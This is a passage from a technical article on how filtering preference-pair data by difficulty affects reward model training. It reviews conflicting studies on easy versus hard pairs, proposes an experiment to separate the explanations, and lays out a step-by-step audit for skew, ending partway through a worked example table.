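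### Pairs with no right answer

Some of the pairs the filter removes aren't worth keeping. If careful readers would split evenly between the two responses, training on either label teaches an ordinary reward model a preference that doesn't exist.

Some labels may not record a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion or invent one on the spot, especially about values. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, keeping every dissenting label for the sake of diversity would also keep a lot of noise. But removing annotators changed the verdicts in a consistent direction, so a developer would need to check that those annotators were careless and didn't simply hold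 different views.

Ambiguity can also make the filter's skew milder than the first calculation suggested, at least among pairs a model can learn from. Suppose half of the invented pool's 20,000 hard pairs have a right answer, and that 90% of their labels are correct and the model ranks 70% of them correctly. The other half are ambiguous, so the label and the model's choice are both coin flips. Average accuracy across all the hard pairs is still 70% for the labels and 60% for the model. The filter now keeps 66% of the pairs with a right answer, and their share of the dataset falls only from 10% to 8.3%.

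However, those pairs are still worth less after filtering, equivalent to about 5,450 clean pairs instead of 6,400, because the model makes too many mistakes for filtering to help when 90% of the labels were already correct. The filter also keeps 5,000 of the 10,000 ambiguous pairs, which make up 43% of the remaining hard pairs. It keeps the half whose labels happen to match the model's predictions, so an even split now looks like agreement.

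Raising the threshold doesn't reliably remove ambiguous pairs either. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A Skywork reward model scored 0.494. Two models they trained on MultiPref scored slightly lower, at 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with every annotator's label. Letting annotators skip pairs can remove ambiguity without favouring one side, but they will see only a small fraction of a pool of millions.

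## Whether easy or hard pairs train a better reward model

Losing hard pairs matters only if the reward model would have learned something from them that it can't learn from the remaining pairs. The direct way to test this is to train one model on easy pairs and another on hard pairs, then compare them. Researchers have done this several times and reached opposite conclusions.

### Evidence for easy pairs

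In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from the problems that usually come with it. They treated the scores of one reward model, the oracle, as the truth and called a pair easy if its two responses scored far apart. They trained reward models, DPO policies and policies using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially with smaller starting models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute.

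This is the cleanest test of the question because the oracle keeps hard pairs from being confused with mislabelled ones. But the gap between an oracle's scores measures how much better one response is, not how hard the difference is to see. In the Schrödinger's cat example, one answer is wrong, so a true oracle would score the two far apart and the pair would count as easy. The pair would still be hard for the reward model that scored the answers 0.01 apart. The oracle result therefore applies to pairs of nearly equal quality, and may not apply to pairs where one response has a serious but well-hidden mistake.

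Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reach a similar conclusion and offer a mathematical reason. Suppose readers prefer the chosen response with probability $p$. If many readers labelled the pair, the loss would give the two possible labels weights of $p$ and $1-p$. With only one label, all the weight goes to the recorded choice. For a pair with margin $m$, the difference between the two losses is

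$$\left[p\log\sigma(m) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)\right] - \log\sigma(m) = -(1-p)\,m$$

Lin and colleagues square this error and average it over the dataset:

$$\text{MSE} = \left[\text{Var}(p) + (1-\bar{p})^2\right] \times E[m^2]$$

The first factor shrinks when the average preference $\bar{p}$ is strong and when preferences vary little between pairs, so they recommend keeping pairs with large, consistent differences. Collecting more labels per pair would also reduce the error, but they calculate that a close pair can need up to 97 labels to estimate $p$ to within 10 percentage points.

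The formula is flawed because splitting the error into two factors requires $p$ and $m$ to be unrelated, but Lin and colleagues define $p$ as $\sigma(m)$. With that definition, the squared error for one pair is $(m\,\sigma(-m))^2$, which is zero at a margin of 0, peaks at about 0.08 at a margin of 1.28, and falls to 0.02 at a margin of 3. By this measure, moderately close pairs do the most harm and exact ties do none.

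The argument is stronger when stated in terms of gradients. A single label shifts a pair's gradient weight by $1-p$, which is 0.5 for a tie and 0.05 for a pair on which 95% of readers agree. But these shifts average out over many pairs, and in statistical theory, labels on hard pairs are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label carries about the margin is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 for a tie and 0.048 at 95% agreement, because a nearly certain outcome reveals little. The theory doesn't settle the question, since this advantage disappears when the two responses are nearly identical and the model has no difference to learn from.

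Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and used it to measure the score gap in each pair. They kept between 40% and 90% of the pairs, starting with the largest gaps, and trained new reward models on them. They then used each new reward model for reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 compare the policy's answers with the chosen responses in the test set. The table shows win rates in percent, with the best share of data for each method in brackets.

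| Starting model | All pairs | Random pairs | Pairs with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |

Pairs with large gaps gave the best results with all three models. Some of this is luck, since a random 60% of the data also beat the full set by 4.5 points with Mistral, but large-gap pairs beat random pairs by at least 6 points each time. Keeping only the pairs with the very largest gaps generally did worse than keeping 50% to 60% of the data, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward model then learns too simple a preference.

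However, the reward models' accuracy on HH-RLHF test pairs hardly changed. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the chosen response, did improve, but doubling every score can raise that average without changing any rankings. The evidence for large gaps therefore comes mainly from the policies.

When Lin and colleagues started with the smallest gaps instead, the reward models scored below 50%, worse than guessing.

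### Evidence for hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite, keeping the pairs with the lowest implicit reward margins. They computed each pair's margin under a finished 8-billion-parameter DPO policy and kept the lowest 10%. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on those pairs and tested it on RewardBench. They did this for each of four datasets: SHP, UltraFeedback, the 80,000-pair set that later seeded the Skywork pipeline, and the RLHFlow mixture.

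| Dataset | Pairs used | Total | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Lowest 10% | 70.6 | 63.4 | 55.3 |
| | Random 10% | 68.8 | 51.6 | 55.9 |
| | All 385,000 | 70.1 | 60.4 | 56.2 |
| Skywork | Lowest 10% | 75.9 | 77.9 | 61.4 |
| | Random 10% | 71.9 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| | All 77,000 | 78.1 | 68.9 | 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Lowest 10% | 73.3 | 64.3 | 69.0 |
| | Random 10% | 70.2 | 59.8 | 68.9 |
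| | All 61,000 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | Lowest 10% | 75.2 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| | Random 10% | 73.9 | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| | All 100,000 | 75.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |

The selected pairs beat a random 10% on total score for every dataset, but they beat the full set only on SHP. The paper calls the total an average, though it doesn't match the plain mean of the benchmark's four sections. On that mean, the selected pairs would narrowly beat the full set on every dataset except Skywork. The paper also reports that the selected pairs beat the full set in over 67.5% of cases, but its reward-model table shows 11 of 20 (55%).

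Compared with training on the full Skywork set, training on the selected tenth raised the Chat Hard score by nine points but lowered the reasoning score by 22. A random tenth lowered reasoning by 20 points, so most of that drop comes from using only a tenth of the data. On RLHFlow, however, the selected tenth lowered reasoning by more than seven points, while a random tenth lowered it by less than two.

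Qi and colleagues justify their method by noting that the gradient weight grows as the margin shrinks towards zero. The weight keeps growing below zero, where the policy contradicts the label. They call negative margins undesirable in the derivation, but their ranking uses the signed margin, so it first selects the most negative pairs, which a consistency filter would drop first. If the policy agreed with 80% of the labels, 20% of the margins would be negative, and the policy would contradict the label on every pair in the selected 10%.

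If so, the policy must have been mistaken about many of those pairs, because reward models trained on them scored between 70% and 76%, which would be nearly impossible if most of the labels were wrong. Training on the lowest-ranked 5% of SHP gave a total of only 62.8%, eight points below training on the lowest 10%. Wrong labels may be concentrated in that 5%, but halving the data could also have lowered the score, and the paper has no random 5% for comparison.

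Response length explains only part of the gain. On Skywork data, the longest 10% of pairs gave 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for the lowest-margin pairs.

### Indirect evidence from policies

Most other experiments on this question train policies with DPO or a similar method and measure the quality of the policy's answers. A pair could therefore help a reward model rank responses without improving the policy's answers in these tests.

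*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* divides UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trains a DPO policy on 5,000 pairs from each group. Policies trained on pairs with larger differences had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

Gao and colleagues measured difficulty by loss on held-out pairs and trained DPO policies on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 27.1% with a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% with a Llama model. When they instead used a public reward model to find and flip suspect labels, the win rate rose by less than a point.

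They attribute the harm from hard pairs to limited model capacity. To test this, they trained Qwen models of three sizes on a cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs, ordered from easiest to hardest, and noted where the win rate peaked. The 3-billion-parameter model peaked after 64% of the pairs, the 7-billion model after 71% and the 14-billion model after 81%.

Their examples suggest a second cause. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is written in a childish voice, with giggling and bouncing. One of the three hardest pairs answers a yes-or-no question. Its chosen response gushes in much the same way, and its rejected response is "Yes." Gao and colleagues agree that the labels on this pair and another of the three are wrong. By contrast, pairs about 60% of the way up the ranking had correct labels but required long addition, or translation from Japanese to Filipino.

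Discarding such pairs lowered the Mistral policy's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Trained on the easiest half, it scored 14.5%, compared with 30.4% for ordinary DPO. Including another 10% of the pairs raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing mathematics pairs and to the policy's tendency to give correct answers in the wrong format. The other three models they tested lost much less.

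Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two selections. They noticed that earlier work recommended large margins when the margin came from a reward model and small ones when it came from the policy itself. Their score subtracts the second from the first:

$$M = |\text{reward model's margin}| - |\text{policy's implicit margin}|$$

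A high score means that the pair is easy for the reward model, which rates the two responses far apart, but hard for the policy, which has not yet learned the difference. The top 40% of about 60,000 pairs were used to train policies with SimPO, a variant of DPO whose implicit reward is the average log-probability of a response's words, so the margins don't all start at zero as they do in DPO. Compared with a random 40%, the selected pairs raised the length-corrected win rate by 2.5 points for one starting model and 6.2 for the other. The combined score also did better than either margin alone.

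The absolute values are meant to guard against mistakes by the reward model, which supplied the labels. In one pair, it preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. Subtracting signed margins would give 11.7, about seven times the average, and put a wrong label near the top of the selection. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, which is below average. But the formula also demotes pairs where the label is right and the policy is badly wrong, and the policy has a lot to learn from these hard pairs.

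| Study | Measure of difficulty | Model trained | Data kept | Test | Better pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | Score gap under an oracle | Reward models and policies | Easiest 20%, among others | Comparison with the full set | Easy |
| Lin and colleagues | Size of the gap under a reward model trained on the pool | Reward models, 3B and 7B | 40% to 90% | HH-RLHF accuracy and policy win rate | Easy |
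| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit margin under another policy | Reward model, 2B | 10% | RewardBench | Hard |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Difference in ratings | DPO policy | 5,000 pairs per group | AlpacaEval 2 | Easy |
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out loss | DPO policies, 3B to 14B | 50% in the main test | Chat win rates | Easy to medium |
| Huang and colleagues | Two margins combined | SimPO and DPO policies, 8B and 9B | 40% | Chat win rates | Easy for the judge, hard for the policy |

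### Label noise

The most obvious explanation for the advantage of easy pairs is that their labels are more accurate. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the recorded labels less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) similarly reports that labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were less accurate on pairs where the model was less confident.

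A rule that selects uncertain examples will also favor noisy ones. *LESSER* (2026) shows this with mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. The experiment replaced the correctness scores with coin flips for half of 512 problems, then picked the 128 problems whose success rate was closest to 50%. Of those, 111 had random scores, compared with the 64 expected by chance.

If the oracle result holds, label noise can't be the whole explanation. Easy pairs still did better there, even though hard pairs have no wrong labels if the labels follow the oracle's scores exactly. Gao and colleagues' flipping experiment rules out only that most of their hardest 40% of pairs were mislabelled. Qi and colleagues' results show that low-margin pairs in some datasets have mostly usable labels, but not that noise is harmless, since they never checked the labels or trained on corrected ones.

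### Model capacity

Small models may be unable to learn the distinctions in hard pairs. Wibisono and colleagues found that smaller models benefited more from easy pairs, and Gao and colleagues found that more of the data suited larger models. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model did best with 40% of the data, and the two 7-billion-parameter models did best with 50% and 60%. *CircuitLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a 7-billion-parameter model learned more from unfamiliar problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned more from familiar ones.

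Gao and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same labelled pairs, so a difference in label noise can't explain the trend, but a difference in how the models sort the pairs could. If each model ranks the pairs by its own loss, a larger model probably places mislabelled pairs closer to the end of the ranking. It could then train on 81% of the data before reaching them, while a smaller model would reach them sooner.

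Capacity also doesn't explain the main conflict. The one reward model that did well on hard pairs, Qi and colleagues', was the smallest of those with a stated size, at 2 billion parameters.

### Amount of data

Easy pairs could work better when there are few training pairs, because a model has to learn basic distinctions before fine ones. Sorscher and colleagues' work on images supports this. But the preference studies show the opposite pattern, since Qi and colleagues kept as few as 6,000 hard pairs, while Lin and colleagues kept about 50,000 or more easy ones.

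Both teams also compared their selections with random sets, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* used 5,000 pairs in each group. The amount of data alone therefore can't explain why the selected pairs beat others in the same study, but it can explain some of the gains over full datasets. When Qi and colleagues trained DPO policies on the Skywork pairs, the length-corrected win rate was 18.1% with the full set, 19.6% with a random 10% and 20.6% with the lowest-margin pairs. Using less data therefore accounted for 1.5 points of the apparent 2.5-point gain from selection.

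On SHP, increasing the share of low-margin pairs used for training from 10% to 100% changed the reward model's total score by less than a point in either direction. Because ten times as many pairs made so little difference, SHP is poorly suited to testing whether the effect of difficulty depends on the number of pairs.

### Whose difficulty the study measures

The studies apply "easy" and "hard" to different pairs. For example, a margin of −8 means the scoring model rates the rejected response far above the chosen one. A pair with that margin ranks among the hardest under Qi and colleagues' signed margin. It would rank among the easiest under the absolute gap that Lin and colleagues used, and they would keep it.

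The measures differ even when the sign of the margin is ignored. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by held-out loss, and found that the groups' margins overlapped heavily, whether the margins came from a public reward model or from GPT-4's ratings. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit and external margins, but a strong one between the implicit margins of models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The kind of margin therefore seems to matter more than the size of the model that produces it.

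Qi and colleagues' tests with other scoring models are consistent with this. They selected Skywork pairs using three policies, and the resulting reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9%. The lowest score came from using the 2-billion-parameter model that the reward model was trained from, so choosing pairs that were hard for the learner itself brought no extra benefit. In DPO, however, Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter policy learned slightly better from its own ranking than from a 3-billion-parameter policy's.

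Results differ most sharply on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which two of the teams used. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs with the smallest gaps, and these did worse than guessing. Qi and colleagues trained one on the pairs with the lowest margins, and it scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for a model trained on a random tenth of the data and 71.1% for one trained on the full set.

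Differences between the scoring models may explain this. Lin and colleagues scored pairs with a model that had just trained on them. If a label contradicts the general pattern in the data, training pulls that pair's margin up from a negative value towards zero, so a margin near zero can indicate such a label. Qi and colleagues used a general chat policy, whose low margins indicate pairs where its preferences differ from the annotators'. Many of those labels could be consistent with the rest of the dataset. The tests also differed, so this comparison doesn't prove it, but no other explanation fits both results as well.

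"Hard" can also describe a prompt. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports gains of up to 47% from GRPO training on the hardest examples, which it identifies by sampling several answers from the starting model. This result doesn't directly apply to preference pairs, because a hard prompt can have one excellent answer and one terrible one, which are easy to tell apart.

### Whether the test contains hard cases

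A reward model trained on easy pairs will look good on a test made of easy pairs. Qi and colleagues' results support this. Models trained on the low-margin pairs beat those trained on random pairs on Chat Hard for all four datasets, by 1.6 to 13.6 points, but did worse on reasoning for three. WorldPM's forum data showed a similar split, with close votes giving better results on RM-Bench and wide leads giving better results on RewardBench.

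The studies that favour easy pairs mostly didn't look for such a split. Lin and colleagues tested accuracy on HH-RLHF's own noisy labels and then judged policies on chat prompts. Huang and colleagues used only chat benchmarks. Gao and colleagues did test other skills, and their Mistral policy got worse at mathematics. Easy pairs could still improve average performance while weakening the judgements that require the most care.

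Some developers favor neither easy nor hard pairs. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models to judge how well language models use software tools, samples pairs across the full range of preference strength. *DC-W2S* (2026) covers reward models that grade individual steps of biological reasoning. It reports that training mainly on trivially easy examples or mainly on noisy ones hinders learning, and instead samples evenly from four levels of label reliability.

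### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varies all five factors. An experiment that does could start with 150,000 training pairs and use a strong reward model as the oracle, as Aouad and colleagues did in their scaling study.

1. Sort the pairs into thirds by the oracle's score gap. Sort them again by the held-out margin of the model to be trained, measured against the oracle's preferred response. With a random sample as a control, this gives seven training sets.
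2. Label each set in two ways. Clean labels always favour the response that the oracle scores higher. Noisy labels come from a random draw using the Bradley-Terry probability, so close pairs get more wrong labels.
3. Train reward models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from the same family, on 10,000 and on 50,000 pairs, with three random seeds each. This makes 168 runs.
4. Test every model on 2,000 separate pairs from each third of both rankings, with clean labels. The standard error on each group is about one point.

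Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Label noise | Easy pairs win with noisy labels but not with clean ones |
| Model capacity | With clean labels, the small model learns more from easy pairs and the large one from hard pairs |
| Amount of data | The better third changes between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs |
| Whose difficulty | The oracle's ranking and the model's own ranking favour different thirds |
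| Choice of test | Each reward model does best on pairs like those it trained on |

Several of these could be true at once, so the factors need to vary together. The thirds should also have similar mixes of topics and response lengths. Otherwise, an apparent effect of difficulty might come from one third containing more code.

One limitation of the oracle is that its own mistakes count as the truth. A second version could use programs that either pass or fail a thorough set of tests, as in Zhu and colleagues' work on code. Every pair would then have a right answer, and a pair would be hard only because that answer is difficult to see. If hard pairs helped in this version but not in the first, a filter should drop pairs whose responses are almost equally good and keep those in which one response has a serious error that models tend to miss.

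## Auditing a filtered dataset for skew

Studies conflict on whether hard pairs help, so a developer can't assume that removing them is harmless. An audit checks which pairs the filter removed, whether their labels were right, and how removing them affects a reward model. It requires a few thousand human labels and several training runs, and it has to start before filtering begins.

### 1. Set aside a random sample

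The sample should come from the deduplicated pool, before any step that judges quality, including human annotation. Skywork's annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better, so a sample drawn after that step would contain none of those pairs, and an auditor couldn't tell how many were hard and how many were ambiguous.

The filter then processes the sample along with everything else, and the developer records each pair's source, original label, scores and outcome (kept, dropped or flipped). The developer keeps the sampled pairs, and any others with the same prompts, out of training. Counting outcomes requires no human labels, so the sample can be large. In a sample of 20,000 pairs, a language that makes up 1% of the pool has about 200 pairs, enough to estimate its retention rate to within 7 percentage points.

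### 2. Measure difficulty independently

Suppose a filter drops every pair with a negative margin under some reward model, and the audit defines hard pairs as those with a low margin under the same model. The audit will show that the filter dropped the hardest pairs, but this result is useless because it is true by definition. Ignoring the sign of the margin is worse, because a correctly labeled pair that the model gets confidently wrong then counts as easy, and the audit treats its removal as the removal of an obvious error.

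Votes from several people avoid this circularity. With five votes per pair, the developer can group pairs by the size of the majority. The voters need search engines and a way to run code, because otherwise a split vote on two programs may only mean that nobody tested them. At $0.50 a vote, five votes on each of 2,000 pairs cost $5,000.

A language model from a family that the filter didn't use can sort the rest of the sample by difficulty. *CAMEL* (2026) measures a judge's confidence by the gap between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts. On three preference datasets, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose steadily with this gap. The gap doesn't depend on the recorded label, so a wrong label can't make an easy pair look hard. But Qwen3-14B would be a poor choice for auditing SynPref-40M, because it was one of the judges that labelled that dataset. Even models from different families share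 many errors, so some hard pairs will still land in the easy group and the audit will understate the skew. Comparing the model's groups with the human votes shows roughly how often this happens.

A developer can also build pairs with known correct labels. For the mathematics and code parts of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem and used answer keys or unit tests to pick one right and one wrong. For the chat part, they had the model insert a factual error into a good answer, and people checked both versions. Fewer than 200 of 519 chat prompts passed that check. A developer can run a few hundred such pairs through a filter to measure how many correctly labeled hard pairs it drops, but this doesn't measure how common such pairs are in the pool.

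### 3. Compare the pool with the filtered set

The developer plots the retention rate against difficulty, topic, language, source and the signed difference in length (chosen minus rejected). The sign matters because a filter that drops short correct answers may still treat long and short responses equally on average. Some combinations, such as topic and difficulty, need their own plots, because a filter could keep code pairs at a higher rate than any other topic and still drop most of those in which the bug is subtle.

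Total variation distance measures how much the mix of categories changed. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, which equals the percentage of the data that would have to change category to restore the original mix. In the invented pool used earlier to illustrate survival rates, filtering with one model changed the shares of easy, medium and hard pairs from 50%, 30% and 20% to 59.0%, 27.2% and 13.8%, so the distance is (9.0 + 2.8 + 6.2) / 2, or 9 points. For a continuous quantity such as length difference, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic gives the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Significance tests are less useful here because with millions of pairs even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

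Djuhera and colleagues found a skew this way while building UltraMix. Models trained on their first version followed instructions slightly less well than models trained on TuluDPO, the dataset that supplied most of its pairs. The Llama model scored 79.4% on an instruction-following test when trained on the first version and 80.4% when trained on TuluDPO. They then compared the topics in the two datasets.

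| Topic | TuluDPO | First version of UltraMix |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 48.6% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning | 19.0% | 5.8% |
| Coding | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| Mathematics | 5.3% | 24.8% |
| Everything else | 14.4% | 23.6% |

The total variation distance is 33 points, which is very large. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that their filter had removed valuable instruction-following examples. But the first version of UltraMix also drew on four other datasets, so some of the change came from mixing rather than filtering. The paper's figures for TuluDPO also conflict, since elsewhere it gives 38% for information seeking and 17% for mathematics. A cleaner test would compare the merged pool with its filtered version, with both labeled the same way.

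A drop in the share of hard pairs doesn't prove that the filter made mistakes, since even a perfect filter would cause one.

### Testing one feature at a time

The usable-information framework behind one of the screening methods can also detect a shortcut that filtering has strengthened. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang and colleagues turn this framework into ten tests, five questions and their opposites. Each test trains small models on different parts of the input and measures, in bits, how much each part helps predict the label. Anything above 0.01 bits counts as useful. They applied these tests to response length in SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes.

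| Question | Name of test | Bits in SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Does the full text help predict the label? | Viability | 0.117 |
| Does length alone help? | Applicability | 0.066 |
| Does the text help once length is known? | Insufficiency | 0.069 |
| Does the text help with lengths made equal? | Non-exclusivity | 0.031 |
| Does length help once the rest is known? | Necessity | 0.073 |

Repeating the shorter response until it matched the longer one made their lengths equal. In the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, which paid workers labelled, length alone gave only 0.037 bits of information about which response was preferred.

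To audit a filtered dataset, the developer would run the applicability test on the pool and again on the filtered set. The second run needs newly trained models, because averaging the old scores over the surviving pairs doesn't give the right answer. In an earlier calculation, a filter raised the share of pairs in which the longer response wins from 50% to 59%. Knowing which response is longer would then provide 0.024 bits of information about which one wins, up from zero, and length would become a usable shortcut. The viability score will usually rise after filtering because the filter removed pairs whose labels were hard to predict, so the rise isn't evidence of quality.

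These tests can also give misleading results. Zhang and colleagues found that the non-English text in UltraFeedback carried 0.0003 bits of information, out of 0.0247 for the whole dataset, and they removed 15% of the pairs on that basis with little change in accuracy. But they measured the information with T5-base, which was trained mostly on English and may be unable to use text in other languages. A plot of retention by language would have shown the loss of non-English data.

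### 4. Relabel pairs from every group

Human reviewers judge a sample of kept, dropped and flipped pairs from each difficulty group. They shouldn't see the original label or the filter's decision, and they should be able to answer "no preference". Otherwise they have to guess when they have no preference, and about half of those guesses will appear to confirm whatever the filter did. The option matters most for flipped pairs, because flipping the label can't fix an ambiguous pair.

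The 95% margin of error on a percentage $p$ from $n$ pairs is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

| Pairs checked | Margin at 50% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,600 | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |

A sample of about 400 pairs therefore gives a margin of 5 points, but only for the group it was drawn from. If hard pairs make up 13.8% of a filtered set, a random 400 will include about 55 of them, which gives a margin of 13 points for hard pairs. The developer should draw 400 from each group and weight the groups by their true sizes in any overall figure. Three difficulty groups with three outcomes each require nine samples, or 3,600 pairs. With one label per pair, that costs $1,800 at $0.50 a label and takes less than two weeks at the Skywork team's pace.

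### Finding suspect pairs with data maps

Reviewers learn more from pairs that are likely to be informative, and dataset cartography is one way to find them. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, plot each training example by how a model's prediction changes during training. For a preference pair, the two coordinates would be the mean and the standard deviation of the probability that the model gives to the chosen response at $E$ points in training:

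$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sigma(m_e), \qquad \hat s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(\sigma(m_e)-\hat\mu\right)^2}$$

They call the mean confidence and the standard deviation variability. Three invented pairs, measured at four checkpoints, illustrate the regions of the map.

| Probabilities for the chosen response | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.07 | Easy to learn |
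| 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.21 | "Ambiguous" |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" here only means that the model keeps changing its mind. People may agree completely about such a pair.

The original maps used several passes over the training data, but reward models are often trained for only one. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that the same measurements work on held-out data, so a developer can instead score the audit sample at successive checkpoints. The model should again come from a family that wasn't used for filtering.

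Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence reveals wrong labels in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. A simple classifier using only confidence flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They found that 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. Confidence clearly helps find bad examples, but 4% of the 485,000 unflagged examples is over 19,000, more than the roughly 11,400 bad examples among those flagged. The 4% comes from about two examples, so the 19,000 is very uncertain. An audit still has to include kept pairs, since many of the bad examples may be among them.

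The map also can't distinguish wrong labels from real disagreement. Among SNLI examples with five human labels, annotators often disagreed on those with low confidence, and variability added little information about disagreement.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to preference data. The approach scores every response to a prompt and plots the average score against the variance, without training or labels. One scoring method measures how closely each response resembles a GPT-4o answer and costs about $0.005 per sample. This method would miss the error in the Schrödinger's cat example because the two responses differ by only one word.

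Their test for wrong labels would miss close pairs whose order is reversed, which matters in an audit. It computes the cosine similarity between the recorded ratings and the scores, and treats low values as suspect. Ratings of 5 and 4 with scores of 4 and 5 have a similarity of 0.98 even though the order is reversed, while ratings of 5 and 1 with scores of 4 and 3 have a similarity of only 0.90 even though the order is right. Comparing the order directly avoids this problem.

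### 5. Train on matched controls

Relabelling measures what the filter did to the data. To find out whether it matters, the developer trains the same reward model on three sets of equal size, with several random seeds each:

- the filtered set;
- a random set from the pool, with its original labels;
- a second random set from the pool, drawn so that its mix of difficulty matches the filtered set.

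| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Filtered against random | The whole effect of the filter, apart from the loss of data |
| Matched against random | The effect of having fewer hard pairs |
| Filtered against matched | The effect of cleaner labels, and of which pairs the filter chose within each group |

The first difference is the sum of the other two, so a filter can help overall even when skew causes a loss, provided the gain from cleaner labels is larger. The matched set has slightly cleaner labels than the random one because easy pairs have fewer errors. Matching on topic and length as well as difficulty makes the comparison more precise.

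Swayamdipta and colleagues used an equal-size control on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions. A model trained on all the data scored 79.7%. Training on a random third gave 73.3%, training on the third with the highest confidence gave 69.4%, and training on the third with the highest variability gave 78.7%. Without the random third for comparison, the high-confidence third's drop of about ten points could be attributed entirely to selection, but more than six of those points were lost because there was less data.

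Lee and colleagues' results come close to a matched comparison. They trained a Llama policy with SimPO on thirds of UltraFeedback. The third with low variance and high average scores had a win rate of 25.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 4.9% for a random third and 17.5% for the full dataset. The third with low variance and low average scores had a win rate of 5.2%. Both low-variance thirds lacked the prompts whose responses differed most in score, so the gain came mainly from better responses rather than from smaller score differences. A policy learns to write like the chosen responses, so a reward model might benefit less. With DPO and a Mistral model, the third with low variance and high average scores did no better than the random one.

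### 6. Test each difficulty group separately

The final test uses pairs from the sample set aside at the start, with human-checked labels and equal numbers from each difficulty group. Pairs on which reviewers had no preference can't count towards accuracy, but if a reward model gives one response a probability of 0.9 on most of them, it has learned preferences that people don't hold.

When two models are tested on the same pairs, the difference in their accuracy comes only from pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If that happens on 150 of 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 percentage points. With 400 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, it is 3.8 points.

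### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has 500,000 pairs and keeps only those where two reward models both agree with the label. The developer then divides all the pairs into three groups using confidence scores from an unrelated judge, after checking those scores against human votes. Reviewers relabel 400 kept and 400 dropped pairs from each group.

| Group | Pairs in pool | Kept | Right, wrong, no preference among kept | Right, wrong, no preference among dropped |
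|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 250,000 | 210,000 (84%) | 97%, 1%, 2% | 40%, 48%, 12% |
| Medium | 150,000 | 93,000 (62%) | 89%, 5%, 6% | 52%, 32%, 16% |
| Hard | 100,000 | 40,000 (40%) | 70%, 12%, 18% | 55%, 21%, 24% |

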